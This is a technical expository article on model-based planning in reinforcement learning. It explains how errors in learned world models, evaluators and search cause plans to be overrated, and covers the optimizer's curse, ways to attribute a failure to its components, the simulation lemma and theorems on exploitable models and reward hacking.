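# Prediction errors and evaluator errors in planning with learned models

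## How a planner scores actions, and where errors enter

In model-based planning, a program chooses actions by simulating them first. It proposes many courses of action, uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict where each would lead, scores the predictions, and carries out the course with the best score. Researchers use the method to control robots, mostly simulated ones, and to play board games and video games. The predictions usually come from a neural network trained on past experience, as the scores often do, and both always contain some error.

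Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, describe a simple example of how planning can go wrong. In one standard simulated control task, a program has to move a cup so that a ball tied to it by a string lands inside. A common failure was a plan that sent the ball into the cup through its bottom. The learned model predicted that the ball would pass through and earn a high reward, but the bottom of the cup is solid in the simulator that stood in for the real world.

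The model had learned about collisions. When Lutter and colleagues ran ordinary action sequences through it, it correctly predicted that the ball would hit the cup. Only a search over many sequences found one for which the model failed to predict the collision.

### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the usual definitions. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and velocities of the cup and ball. An action is what the program does in that state, such as pushing the cup. A reward is a number that measures how good that action is in that state, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state.

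The program tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below one. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the program follows a given policy from there. The program has to learn an estimate of this function.

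A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a simulated sequence of steps called a rollout, and the number of steps is the horizon. The evaluator scores the predicted outcome. It may be a learned reward model, a value function, or something simpler. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), for example, it is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal, after an encoder network has compressed both into lists of numbers. The planner is the search procedure that proposes action sequences and keeps the ones that score best.

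### The score of a plan

A plan is a list of actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}$, where $H$ is the horizon. Its score adds up the predicted rewards along the way and then adds an estimate of everything that comes later:

$$
\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r(\hat s_t, a_t) \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t), \quad \hat s_0 = s_0 .
$$

The hats mark what the program has learned or predicted. It has learned the world model $\hat f$, the reward model $\hat r$ and the value function $\hat V$, and it uses the world model to predict the states $\hat s_1, \hat s_2, \dots$. The starting state $s_0$ has no hat because the program observes it, and $\gamma$ and $H$ have none because the designer sets them.

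Both parts of the evaluator take predicted states as input. Even a value function that is perfectly accurate on real states will therefore return a misleading score if the world model gives it a state that will never occur. An inaccurate score is thus not enough to show that the evaluator is at fault.

Planners differ in how much of the formula they learn. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduces TD-MPC, which learns all of it, using separate networks for the dynamics, the reward and the final value. TD-MPC is a latent world model, meaning that it predicts a compressed representation of the future instead of images or physical states. Lutter and colleagues learned only $\hat f$. They computed the reward from the distance to the goal and used no final value. The ball-in-cup failure is therefore unusually easy to diagnose, since the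 world model was the only learned part. When they ran the same planner with the simulator in place of the learned model, it rarely overestimated its reward.

Without a final value, the planner can't account for anything past the horizon, which for the ball in the cup was 0.75 seconds, or 19 steps. Lengthening the horizon lets small errors accumulate, because each prediction builds on the one before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the final value lets TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, avoid such long rollouts.

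A shorter horizon makes the planner rely less on the world model and more on the value function. If every step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted return is 100, and the first three steps supply about 3 of it. A planner that looks three steps ahead, as TD-MPC2 does, takes the other 97 from $\hat V$. The length of the horizon, which is a design choice, therefore partly determines which component's errors can do the most damage.

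### How the search works

The simplest search, random shooting, draws a batch of random action sequences, scores them all and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM) improves on it by working in rounds:

1. Sample a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which at first is broad.
2. Roll each sequence out in the world model and compute its score.
3. Keep the small group with the best scores, the "elites", and discard the rest.
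4. Shift and reshape the distribution to fit the elites, then sample again.

After the last round, the centre of the distribution becomes the plan. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which plans from camera images, runs 30 rounds of 300 sequences, with 30 elites in each round, so it scores 9,000 candidates for one plan. CEM can still settle on a local optimum, and it gets harder to use as the number of possible actions grows.

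Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the planner in TD-MPC, resamples action sequences around the top candidates, giving each candidate a weight that rises exponentially with its score. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible plans one action at a time. It runs more simulations on branches that have scored well or that it has seldom tried, and it uses a value function to score the states where it stops. MuZero, a program for board games and Atari, combined this search with a learned world model.

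A fourth approach moves the search into training. The program learns a policy from simulated experience in the world model, then uses that policy to choose actions without searching. DreamerV3 is the best-known system of this kind. It can exploit a faulty model just as a planner can, but the exploit is stored in the policy.

Planners such as CEM and MPPI usually execute only the first action of a plan, observe the resulting state, and plan again. This is called model predictive control (MPC), or simply replanning. It limits the harm from bad predictions, since a later plan may correct a mistake about the tenth step before that step arrives. When Lutter and colleagues made their planner replan less often, the reward on ball-in-cup and on a walking task dropped a lot for models that predict a spread of next states, but held up for models that give a single prediction. Even when a planner replans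 every hundredth of a second, as it did in the standard ball-in-cup set-up, a new plan can exploit the same error in the model as the last one.

### Why the best score is usually too good

Suppose ten plans are all truly worth 50 points, and the program's score for each is off by a random amount, typically about 10 points. Each score is unbiased, but the program picks the plan with the highest score, which will be about 65 on average. With a thousand plans, the highest score will be about 82 on average, though the chosen plan is still worth 50.

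Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the same effect in randomized experiments, where an experimenter who picks the treatment with the highest estimate, and then uses that estimate as a forecast, will forecast too high. The paper distinguishes this inflation from regret, which is the true value of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. Regret depends only on which option the experimenter picks. In the ten-plan example, regret is zero because all the plans are equally good, even though the result falls far short of the program's estimate. A planner can overestimate the plan it chooses and still choose well, so an inflated score is weak evidence of a bad decision.

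In practice, these errors do more harm than random noise would, because they tend to be largest for states and actions that are rare in the training data, and nearby plans share them. In model exploitation, an error in the world model gives one candidate too high a score, CEM samples its next round around that candidate, and the elites can soon consist of plans that rely on the same error. Errors in the evaluator attract the search in the same way.

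Good average accuracy offers little protection, because a model can be accurate across the data as a whole and still fail at the one point that the optimization selects. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst fits a simple model to data and then picks the treatment that the model rates highest. The treatment's real payoff is zero, so none of the forecast gain is real. Lutter and colleagues found that a model with a larger average error can also lead to better plans. On ball-in-cup, the planner earned a high reward only with a model that used coarse time steps of about 1/25 of a second, even though that model's average prediction error was roughly ten times that of a model with steps half as long. Their explanation is that the exact path of the ball after a collision hardly matters for this task, as long as the ball cannot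 pass through the cup.

### Three ways to end up with a bad plan

The first is prediction error, where the world model predicts a different outcome from the one that occurs. The ball in the cup is one example. Another is the simulated humanoid that Lutter and colleagues tried to make stand. None of their models worked for this task, and the planner found action sequences for which the model predicted that the body would float in midair. The predicted reward was higher than the real one at almost every step.

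An evaluator error is a wrong score for a real outcome. Suppose the world model correctly predicts that the ball will bounce off the rim, but the value function rates a ball near the rim as almost caught because such balls usually went in in its training data. The plan then fails even though the prediction was right. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found such errors when they added a planner to MR.Q, a system that normally acts from a learned policy. MR.Q's value estimates then rose well above the actual returns in nearly every test environment, and its performance fell on most tasks. Its world model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which gained from the same kind of search on most of the tasks in one standard suite.

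Search failure needs no learned part to be wrong. Chang and colleagues show this with a chain of states in which one action out of ten moves forward and the other nine lead to a dead end for good. Only an unbroken run of the right action ever earns anything. If the planner samples $m$ random plans of $n$ steps, the chance that at least one of them is good is

$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10^{\,n}}\right)^m .
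$$

If each step has ten possible actions, the chance that 1,000 random samples include the best plan is about 0.63 for three-step plans and one in ten million for ten-step plans, even with a perfect world model and a perfect value function. Real planners do better than blind sampling, often by drawing some candidates from a learned policy, but the best plan still becomes harder to find as plans get longer.

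A subtler version arises when a plan must be a fixed sequence of moves. In an example from Murphy, going down earns 20 for certain. Going up leads at random to one of two places, each of which requires a different second move to win a prize of 30. A program that goes up and checks where it has landed before choosing its second move always wins the 30. A planner that must fix both moves in advance would win only half the time, so it scores "up" at 15 and goes down. Replanning after the first move cannot help, because going down has already ruled out the 30. Every prediction and score is correct, but the planner never evaluates the best strategy because no fixed sequence of moves can express it.

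### Learning from fixed data and learning by acting

How long an error lasts depends on where the training data comes from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines offline learning as finding the best policy possible from a fixed dataset alone. The program cannot try an action to see what happens. Lutter and colleagues trained their models this way, using 500 attempts per task recorded from another program at five stages of its training. When they used only data from random actions, the planner could swing a pole up but not balance it, because random actions never bring the pole close to upright and the model therefore had no training data for those states.

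In online learning, the program repeatedly acts, records the results and trains on them. This gives it a chance to correct errors that make bad plans score well. A plan to push the ball through the cup, for example, would fail, and the failure would join the training data. TD-MPC learns this way. Its model is still poor early in training, and the model's bias would dominate the planning if the horizon were long, so Hansen and colleagues start with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually. New data does not correct every error, however. MR.Q's value estimates became inflated even though it was learning online. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the planner, which chose the actions that went into the data, and the separate policy whose actions the value function scored as it learned.

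When a chosen plan does worse than its score, you can seldom tell from the failed run alone whether the prediction or the evaluation was wrong, because either error can make the score too high. You also can't tell whether a better plan existed, because the planner would have rejected that plan or never sampled it, so nobody saw what it would have done.

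## Dividing one failure between prediction, evaluation and search

Researchers who work in a simulator can reset it to the moment of the decision, carry out the chosen plan, and apply the learned evaluator to the actual outcome. They can then use this score to divide the gap between the planner's score and the plan's true value into prediction error and evaluator error.

### Splitting the gap

Write $\hat o$ for the outcome that the world model predicts for a plan, and $o$ for the outcome that occurs. Let $\hat U$ be the learned evaluator and $U$ the true worth of an outcome. The plan's score is then $\hat U(\hat o)$ and its true worth is $U(o)$. Adding and subtracting $\hat U(o)$ gives

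$$
\hat U(\hat o) - U(o) \;=\; \underbrace{\hat U(\hat o) - \hat U(o)}_{\text{prediction part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat U(o) - U(o)}_{\text{evaluator part}} .
$$

The prediction part is the difference between the learned evaluator's scores for the predicted and real outcomes. The evaluator part is the evaluator's error on the real outcome. The two parts can cancel, so a score can be exactly right even when both the prediction and the evaluator are wrong.

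Papers on planning from camera images often measure these quantities as costs, where lower is better. *PhyLatent* (2026) compares a "predicted goal cost", computed from the world model's forecast, with an "encoded realized-future cost", computed from the image the simulator produces when it carries out the plan. The difference between the two costs is the prediction part of the failure.

This split replaces the predicted outcome first and the learned evaluator second. Replacing the evaluator first is just as legitimate:

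$$
\hat U(\hat o) - U(o) \;=\; \underbrace{\hat U(\hat o) - U(\hat o)}_{\text{evaluator part}} \;+\; \underbrace{U(\hat o) - U(o)}_{\text{prediction part}} .
$$

The shares attributed to prediction and to the evaluator can depend heavily on which is replaced first. Suppose the world model in a racing game predicts that a plan will take the car to a far corner of the map, where the program has hardly ever been. The evaluator gives that outcome 100 points, but its true value is 50. The car actually ends up on a familiar stretch of road, which the evaluator scores at 40 and which is worth 30. The plan's score was therefore 70 points too high. Replacing the prediction first attributes 60 of those points to prediction and 10 to the evaluator. Replacing the evaluator first attributes 50 to the evaluator and 20 to prediction.

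The 40 points whose attribution changes come from both components together. The evaluator is off by 50 on the far corner but only 10 on the road, so its large error matters only because the world model wrongly predicted the corner.

Banks have the same problem when a loss forecast built from several models turns out wrong. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, illustrate it with a sales forecast. The models predict a price of $2 and a volume of 16, for sales of $32, but the actual figures are $1, 10 and $10. Price accounts for $16 of the $22 gap if an analyst puts in the actual price first, but only $10 if the analyst starts with the actual volume, which then accounts for the other $12. Whichever component the analyst corrects first is assigned the whole interaction between the two errors.

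Mei and Lin recommend averaging the results over every order, which here assigns $13 to price and $9 to volume. In the racing example, the average assigns 40 points to prediction and 30 to the evaluator. With two components, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) notes that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of fairness axioms, including that a component that contributes nothing gets nothing.

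Averaging is still a convention. It divides blame fairly but doesn't show how much each repair would gain, which a developer needs to know when deciding which component to improve. The average also requires $U(\hat o)$, the true worth of an outcome that never happened. The first order of replacement requires only carrying out the plan and scoring the result, so it is the practical choice for experiments.

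### Disappointment and regret

The gap just divided is the planner's disappointment, which is the chosen plan's estimated score minus its actual score. It differs from regret, which is the best candidate's actual score minus the chosen plan's. If errors in the world model raise every candidate's estimated score by 20 points, disappointment is 20 points, but the ranking doesn't change and there is no regret. If the planner instead scores the second-best plan correctly but underrates the best plan enough to rank it lower, it chooses the second-best plan, and there is regret but no disappointment.

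An experiment by Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, shows how far apart the two can be. At 300 points in a simulated maze, they had one fixed world model choose among eight short action sequences. They then ran all eight in the simulator and measured how much farther from the subgoal each ended than the model had predicted (as a squared distance between encoded images). They repeated this with candidates from three sources:

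| Source of the eight candidates | Average over-optimism | Real distance of the chosen plan from the subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged gradient search in the world model | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose actions for a given goal | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The search produced about fourteen times as much over-optimism as the proposal network, yet its chosen plans ended up nearly as close to the subgoal. The recorded actions produced almost no over-optimism but gave the worst results. They came from situations similar to the current one but were not selected for the current goal, so few of them led toward it.

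That last problem is one of search, which the split of the score leaves out. Regret does include it:

$$
\text{regret} \;=\; \underbrace{U_{\text{best plan}} - U_{\text{best candidate}}}_{\text{search part}} \;+\; \underbrace{U_{\text{best candidate}} - U_{\text{chosen}}}_{\text{selection part}} .
$$

Better scoring of the same candidates can reduce only the selection part. Liu and colleagues note that if the world model is the only source of error, the selection part is at most the difference between the largest and smallest prediction errors among the candidates. An error shared by all candidates doesn't change this difference, which is why *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) measures the shared part of the prediction error separately from the part that differs between actions.

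The best possible plan is usually unknown, but a plan that works may be available, such as a recorded demonstration. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) took cases where the planner had failed and scored working plans with the planner's own scoring procedure. If the working plan scored better than every candidate, they counted a search failure, because the planner would have chosen that plan if the search had found it. Otherwise they counted a scoring failure, which can come from the world model or the evaluator.

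On development tasks in which the program pushes a T-shaped block into position, 17 of 20 failures were search failures. On a set of robot-arm tasks that includes opening a door, a working plan never scored better than the planner's candidates. Jia and colleagues point out that a longer search might not fix a search failure, and that in a scoring failure the planner may also have missed a plan it would have rated highly.

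### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have studied disappointment for much longer. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced its title as another name for the winner's curse. In its simplest example, with three equally good options and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85.

The effect is smaller when the options have different true values, but it shrinks less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) reported that a simulation error had made the original figures too low. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is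 still 0.21.

A learned value function can overestimate values before any planning starts, because training can itself select for errors. Q-learning, a standard way to train one, moves each estimate towards a target that includes the highest estimated value among the actions available next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) cites a 1993 result that, if errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, taking the maximum over $m$ actions inflates the target by up to $\gamma\varepsilon\,(m-1)/(m+1)$. With ten actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is $0.81\varepsilon$. The evaluator's errors on real outcomes therefore may not average to zero, even if the planner never selects for them.

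The usual remedy is a Bayesian correction, which treats each estimate as noisy evidence and pulls it back towards what is typical for such options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler took this approach, as did an overlapping paper the statistician published a year after theirs. If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction shrinks them all by the same proportion, so the same option still ranks first. Its estimated value is now realistic, which removes the disappointment, but any regret from passing over a better option remains.

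### A worked example with 1,000 plans

The numbers in this example are invented. A planner compares 1,000 candidates whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. The world model adds an error with variance 0.5 to each score, and the evaluator adds another with variance 0.1. The true values and errors are all normally distributed and independent of one another.

The scores then have a variance of 1.6, or a standard deviation of 1.26. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 4.10. Each component contributes to that average in proportion to its variance, so 2.56 of it is real value, 1.28 is prediction error and 0.26 is evaluator error.

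| Perfect component | Winner's score | Winner's true worth | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.10 | 2.56 | 1.54 | 0.68 |
| World model | 3.40 | 3.09 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Evaluator | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| Both | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |

Regret here is measured against the best of the 1,000 candidates. Prediction error causes five-sixths of the original winner's disappointment, whichever error is corrected first, because the two errors add. The shares of regret depend on the order, because each correction also changes which plan wins. Perfecting the evaluator reduces regret by 0.08 if it is done first and by 0.15 if the world model is already perfect, so the evaluator's share of the regret is 12% or 22%.

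More search also helps. With 10,000 candidates and the original errors, the winner's true worth rises from 2.56 to 3.05, close to what a perfect world model would achieve with 1,000. The disappointment also rises, from 1.54 to 1.83, so under these assumptions a planner that searches more overestimates its chosen candidate by more but still makes better choices.

This calculation assumes that prediction errors are independent across candidates, but in a real world model they seldom are, because similar plans share errors. If half of the variance of the prediction error came from an offset common to all 1,000 plans, the winner's true worth would be 2.79 instead of 2.56, even though the world model would be no more accurate on average.

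Errors can also depend on how good a plan is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a formula for normal errors of this kind. If true worth has variance $a$, the total error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then among plans that score above a high threshold $m$ the average true worth is approximately

$$
\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m .
$$

In the example, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.6, so 62.5% of a high score is real if the errors are independent. With a covariance of 0.3, meaning that better plans get more inflated scores, only 59% is real, yet the winner of the 1,000 is worth 2.84. With a covariance of −0.3, 70% is real, but the winner is worth only 2.27. Errors that favour good plans overstate the winner's value more than errors that favour bad plans, but they lead to better choices because they help good plans win.

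Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, do the most damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that optimizing an imperfect measure does only weak harm if its errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, so that pushing the measure higher makes the true result worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the least valuable options have the largest errors, and the expected value of the selected options falls towards its minimum as the selection threshold rises.

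Error variance alone can mislead, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose the evaluator is perfect except that it overrates one plan in a thousand, at random, by 10 points. The variance of its error is still 0.1. But in 63% of searches, at least one of the 1,000 plans is overrated, and the search almost always selects such a plan, although it is usually no better than average. The true worth of the selected plan falls to about 1.1. A perfect world model would now raise it only to about 1.4, while a perfect evaluator would raise it to 2.65. The evaluator is therefore the component to fix, even though its error variance is a fifth of the world model's.

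### Predictions that could never come true

A world model sometimes predicts something that cannot happen, and such an outcome has no true worth, contrary to what we have assumed so far. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies such a case in a simplified video game called Shooter. A ship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets at three targets near the top. Each shot loses 1 point. A hit in the centre of a target earns 20 points and any other hit earns 10. The explosion on the screen shows which kind of hit occurred.

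The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of the current image around that pixel. In the flawed version, the patch is too small to include a bullet just below the target. When a shot hits, the model therefore predicts a garbled explosion that the real game never shows.

A reward function could give a garbled explosion any value and still be right about every image the game can produce, so data from the game can't determine how many points it is worth. Talvitie suggests that 20 would be the most useful value here because it preserves the meaning of a hit in the centre, but that interpretation holds only for this particular flawed model.

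Talvitie's planner tried out each possible action with 50 random rollouts of 20 steps and took the action with the best average return. The experiment compared three reward models:

- A "perfect" one, written from the rules of the game, looked for a proper explosion at each target and gave the correct points.
- A second learned from real images and their rewards.
- A third learned from the world model's own images. Talvitie ran the same actions in the model and in the game side by side, and paired each predicted image with the reward that the game gave at that step.

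The experiment also used two ways of training the world model. One used only real images as input. The other also fed the model its own predictions and trained it to predict the real next image from them, which kept long rollouts more stable.

When the patch was large enough for perfect predictions, the first kind of world model with the perfect reward function worked about as well as a flawless model. The second kind was slightly less accurate, and with it both learned reward models beat the perfect reward function. In another version of the game, the bullseyes moved from side to side in a way the world model could not represent. There, with the perfect reward function, the world model trained only on real images failed badly and the stabler one did much better. The learned reward models again beat the perfect one, and the third reward model did best.

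The version with the small patch gave the clearest result. Planning with the perfect reward function failed with both kinds of world model, because the function detected hits by their explosions, which the models could not draw, and so gave no points for hits. The reward model trained on real images also did poorly. With the more stable world model, planning with the reward model trained on predicted images worked about as well as planning with a perfect model, although the world model still could not predict the explosions.

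Talvitie also proved a bound that explains the remedy. It applies to games without randomness and to rollouts whose actions do not depend on the state. If $s_t$ is the real state after $t-1$ steps and $z_t$ is the state in the world model after the same actions, the average error in the predicted return over $T$ steps is at most

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\,\bigr| .
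$$

Here $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. The bound compares only rewards, so a wrongly predicted state adds nothing to it if $\hat R$ gives that state the reward that the real state would have earned. The more usual kind of bound adds the reward model's error on real states to a penalty for wrong predictions. This penalty treats every wrong state as if it caused an error as large as the largest possible reward. Talvitie showed that the new bound is never looser than a bound of this kind.

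Shooter shows that the component that is wrong need not be the one to repair. With the perfect reward function, the evaluator part of the first split is zero by definition, so all of the disappointment counts as prediction error. Yet changing only the evaluator fixed the planner. The split with the other order of replacement cannot be computed, because it requires the true value of an image that the game cannot produce.

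An impossible prediction can also damage the evaluator. *Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) studied Dyna, which trains a value function partly on steps simulated by the world model. The world model sometimes produces "hallucinated" states that the program can never reach. Real experience never corrects the values of these states, so they depend on how the value function was initialized and how it generalizes. If the program updates a real state's value towards that of a hallucinated state, the real state's value becomes wrong too.

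To test this, they built a grid called Borderworld, with a goal in the centre and a border of squares that no move can reach. They gave the program a world model whose only error was predicting moves into the border, and they set all initial values high. Three versions of Dyna that update the values of real states towards those of simulated states stopped improving early. After 100,000 steps, their value functions still rated the squares beside the border highly, and the program kept heading there instead of to the goal. Ordinary Q-learning, which uses no world model, did not have this problem.

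Two other versions ran the world model backwards to find earlier states that could have led to a real one, and passed values only from real states to simulated ones. Even with the same flaw in the model, they learned faster than Q-learning. The pattern was similar on three standard tasks with learned world models. When balancing a pole on a cart, these two versions reached the best possible behaviour in about 5,000 real steps, while Q-learning had not matched them after 20,000.

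A later, longer version of the paper found exceptions. With a world model trained in advance, two of the three suspect methods beat Q-learning at balancing the pole, and one of the two safe methods did worse than Q-learning on a navigation task. The longer version also explains that new experience may not repair the damage, because a wrongly low value keeps the program away from where the world model is wrong, so the program does not collect the data needed to correct the model.

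In Borderworld, the trained program's values for real squares have large errors, which the split would count as evaluator error. The world model caused these errors by supplying the false steps during training. The split divides the error present when the program makes a choice, so it can't show which component originally caused it.

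## What theory proves about planning with imperfect models and evaluators

Working out how much of a failure came from the world model and how much from the evaluator requires a simulator that can replay the failure. Theorists instead assume limits on how wrong the model and the evaluator can be, and prove how far off a plan's score can be. The best-known result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on how programs should explore.

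### Why prediction errors can cost more

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The most that any policy can earn is then $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $h$ is 100. The lemma uses two measures of error:

- The reward error $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest difference between the learned and the true reward for any state and action.
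- The transition error $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states. If an action really leads left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the model predicts 69% and 31%, then $\delta$ is 0.01.

Now take any policy, and let $\Delta$ be the largest error in its predicted value from any state. The value of a state is the reward for the current step plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, so an error can enter in three places:

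1. The current reward is off by at most $\varepsilon_r$.
2. The model sends a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong states. The values of two states differ by at most $h$, so this adds at most $\gamma\delta h$.
3. The predicted values of the next states are themselves off by at most $\Delta$, which adds at most $\gamma\Delta$.

Hence $\Delta \le \varepsilon_r + \gamma\delta h + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

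$$
\Delta \;\le\; h\,\varepsilon_r \;+\; \gamma h^2\,\delta .
$$

A reward error adds at most its own size to the error in a plan's predicted value at each step, and there are effectively $h$ steps. A transition error can also occur at each step, but each one can put the program in a state whose total future reward is up to $h$ points lower than predicted. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can shift a plan's predicted value by at most 1 point out of 100, while a transition error of 0.01 can shift it by up to 99 points, according to this formula.

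For plans of $H$ steps without discounting, the limit is $H\varepsilon_r + \tfrac{1}{2}H(H-1)\delta$. The two errors have equal weight in a three-step plan. In a 19-step plan, the length Lutter and colleagues used for the ball in the cup, the reward error has a weight of 19 and the transition error a weight of 171.

One of the two factors of $h$ in the transition term comes only from the size of the values. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) writes the lemma with the largest possible return in place of that factor. In a task with a single reward of 1, no state is worth more than 1, so the transition term is at most about $h\delta$. The two kinds of error then have about the same weight, and the usual rule that the effect of prediction errors grows with the square of the horizon doesn't hold.

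The lemma also overcounts. Its derivation lets the model misplace a fresh share $\delta$ of the probability at every step, and with $\delta$ at 0.01 the total passes 100% after a hundred steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the real and predicted futures still have in common, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives

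$$
\Delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \frac{1-\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} .
$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and no error in the rewards, the new formula limits the loss from a transition error of 0.01 to at most 50 points, down from 99. For a transition error of 0.1, the limit falls from 990 points to 91, in a task where no policy can score more than 100.

This bound can't be tightened, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. A program stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The model underestimates that reward by $\varepsilon_r$ and predicts a probability $\delta$ at each step of moving to a state where the reward is always zero. The old formula remains a good approximation when both errors are very small, so in that range the error in estimated value can grow roughly with the square of the horizon.

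These formulas bound disappointment, and a bound on regret follows directly. At worst, the model overrates the policy it ranks first by $\Delta$ and underrates the truly best policy by $\Delta$, so regret is at most $2\Delta$.

### What counts as a small prediction error

The transition error $\delta$ is a probability, but most deep-learning world models predict a single next state and are trained to reduce its squared distance from the real one. In a continuous world, such a prediction is almost never exactly right. Under the lemma's measure, a model that always misses by a millimetre has a transition error of 1, the worst possible value.

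Jiang argues that this mismatch may explain why planners with learned models have a bad reputation for compounding errors, rather than any accumulation of errors peculiar to world models. In theory, these planners do no worse than methods without a world model, and sometimes do better. A small squared distance is enough if the value function computed in the world model is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. That condition fails in ball-in-cup, where a small difference in position separates a ball resting on the bottom of the cup from one that has gone through it.

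Some designers train the model to predict only rewards over several steps, rather than states. Researchers call this objective the MuZero loss, after the game-playing program. Jiang constructed two cases where it fails.

In one of them, the first move leads at random to one of two rooms. The reward is 1 for going left in room A or right in room C, and 0 otherwise. A false model predicts a third room, where either move gives a reward of 0.5. Training replays the recorded moves inside each model and compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. The true model picks a room at random, so it picks the wrong one half the time and has an average squared error of 0.5. The false model always predicts 0.5, so its error is 0.25. Training therefore selects the false model however much data there is, and that model estimates the best policy's value at 0.5 when it is really 1.

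The other case is closer to model exploitation. A program moves left or right a fixed number of times, say 20, and earns 1 point if its last move is left. A false model predicts the correct reward for every sequence except 20 moves to the right, for which it predicts 100 points instead of 0. A program that moves at random produces that sequence about once in a million attempts, so it is almost impossible to distinguish the false model from the true one using ordinary data. A planner that searches the false model thoroughly will choose that sequence.

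### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The simulation lemma concerns the size of an error, but a planner only needs to rank its options correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by order. If $J$ is a policy's true value and $\hat J$ its value in the world model, the model is exploitable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$
J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) .
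$$

The definition follows one for evaluators. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward function hackable if raising its expected return can lower the true expected return. They proved that if a program may use any policy, including randomized ones, every stand-in is hackable except in two degenerate cases, when either reward function rates all policies equally or when both rank all policies in the same order.

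The simplest argument for this comes from a post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Defining and characterising reward hacking*, and allows policies that depend on the past. Suppose the two reward functions never reverse a ranking. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. A program can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between them. Under each reward function, every other policy scores the same as some mixture. If a policy matched a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but a 70% chance under the stand-in, a 65% mixture would beat that policy under the true reward and lose to it under the stand-in, which is a reversal. The percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two rankings are identical.

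The same argument works for world models, but it does not cover policies that choose actions from the current state alone. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a separate proof for those policies. Such a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The theorem applies to any set of these policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and all those that differ from it slightly.

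If the two value functions have different directions of steepest increase at any policy in the open set, some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the set, the two functions must rank all policies the same way, because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the shape of such a function in a small region determines its shape everywhere. An imperfect model therefore cannot be exploited only if it rates all policies equally or ranks them all correctly.

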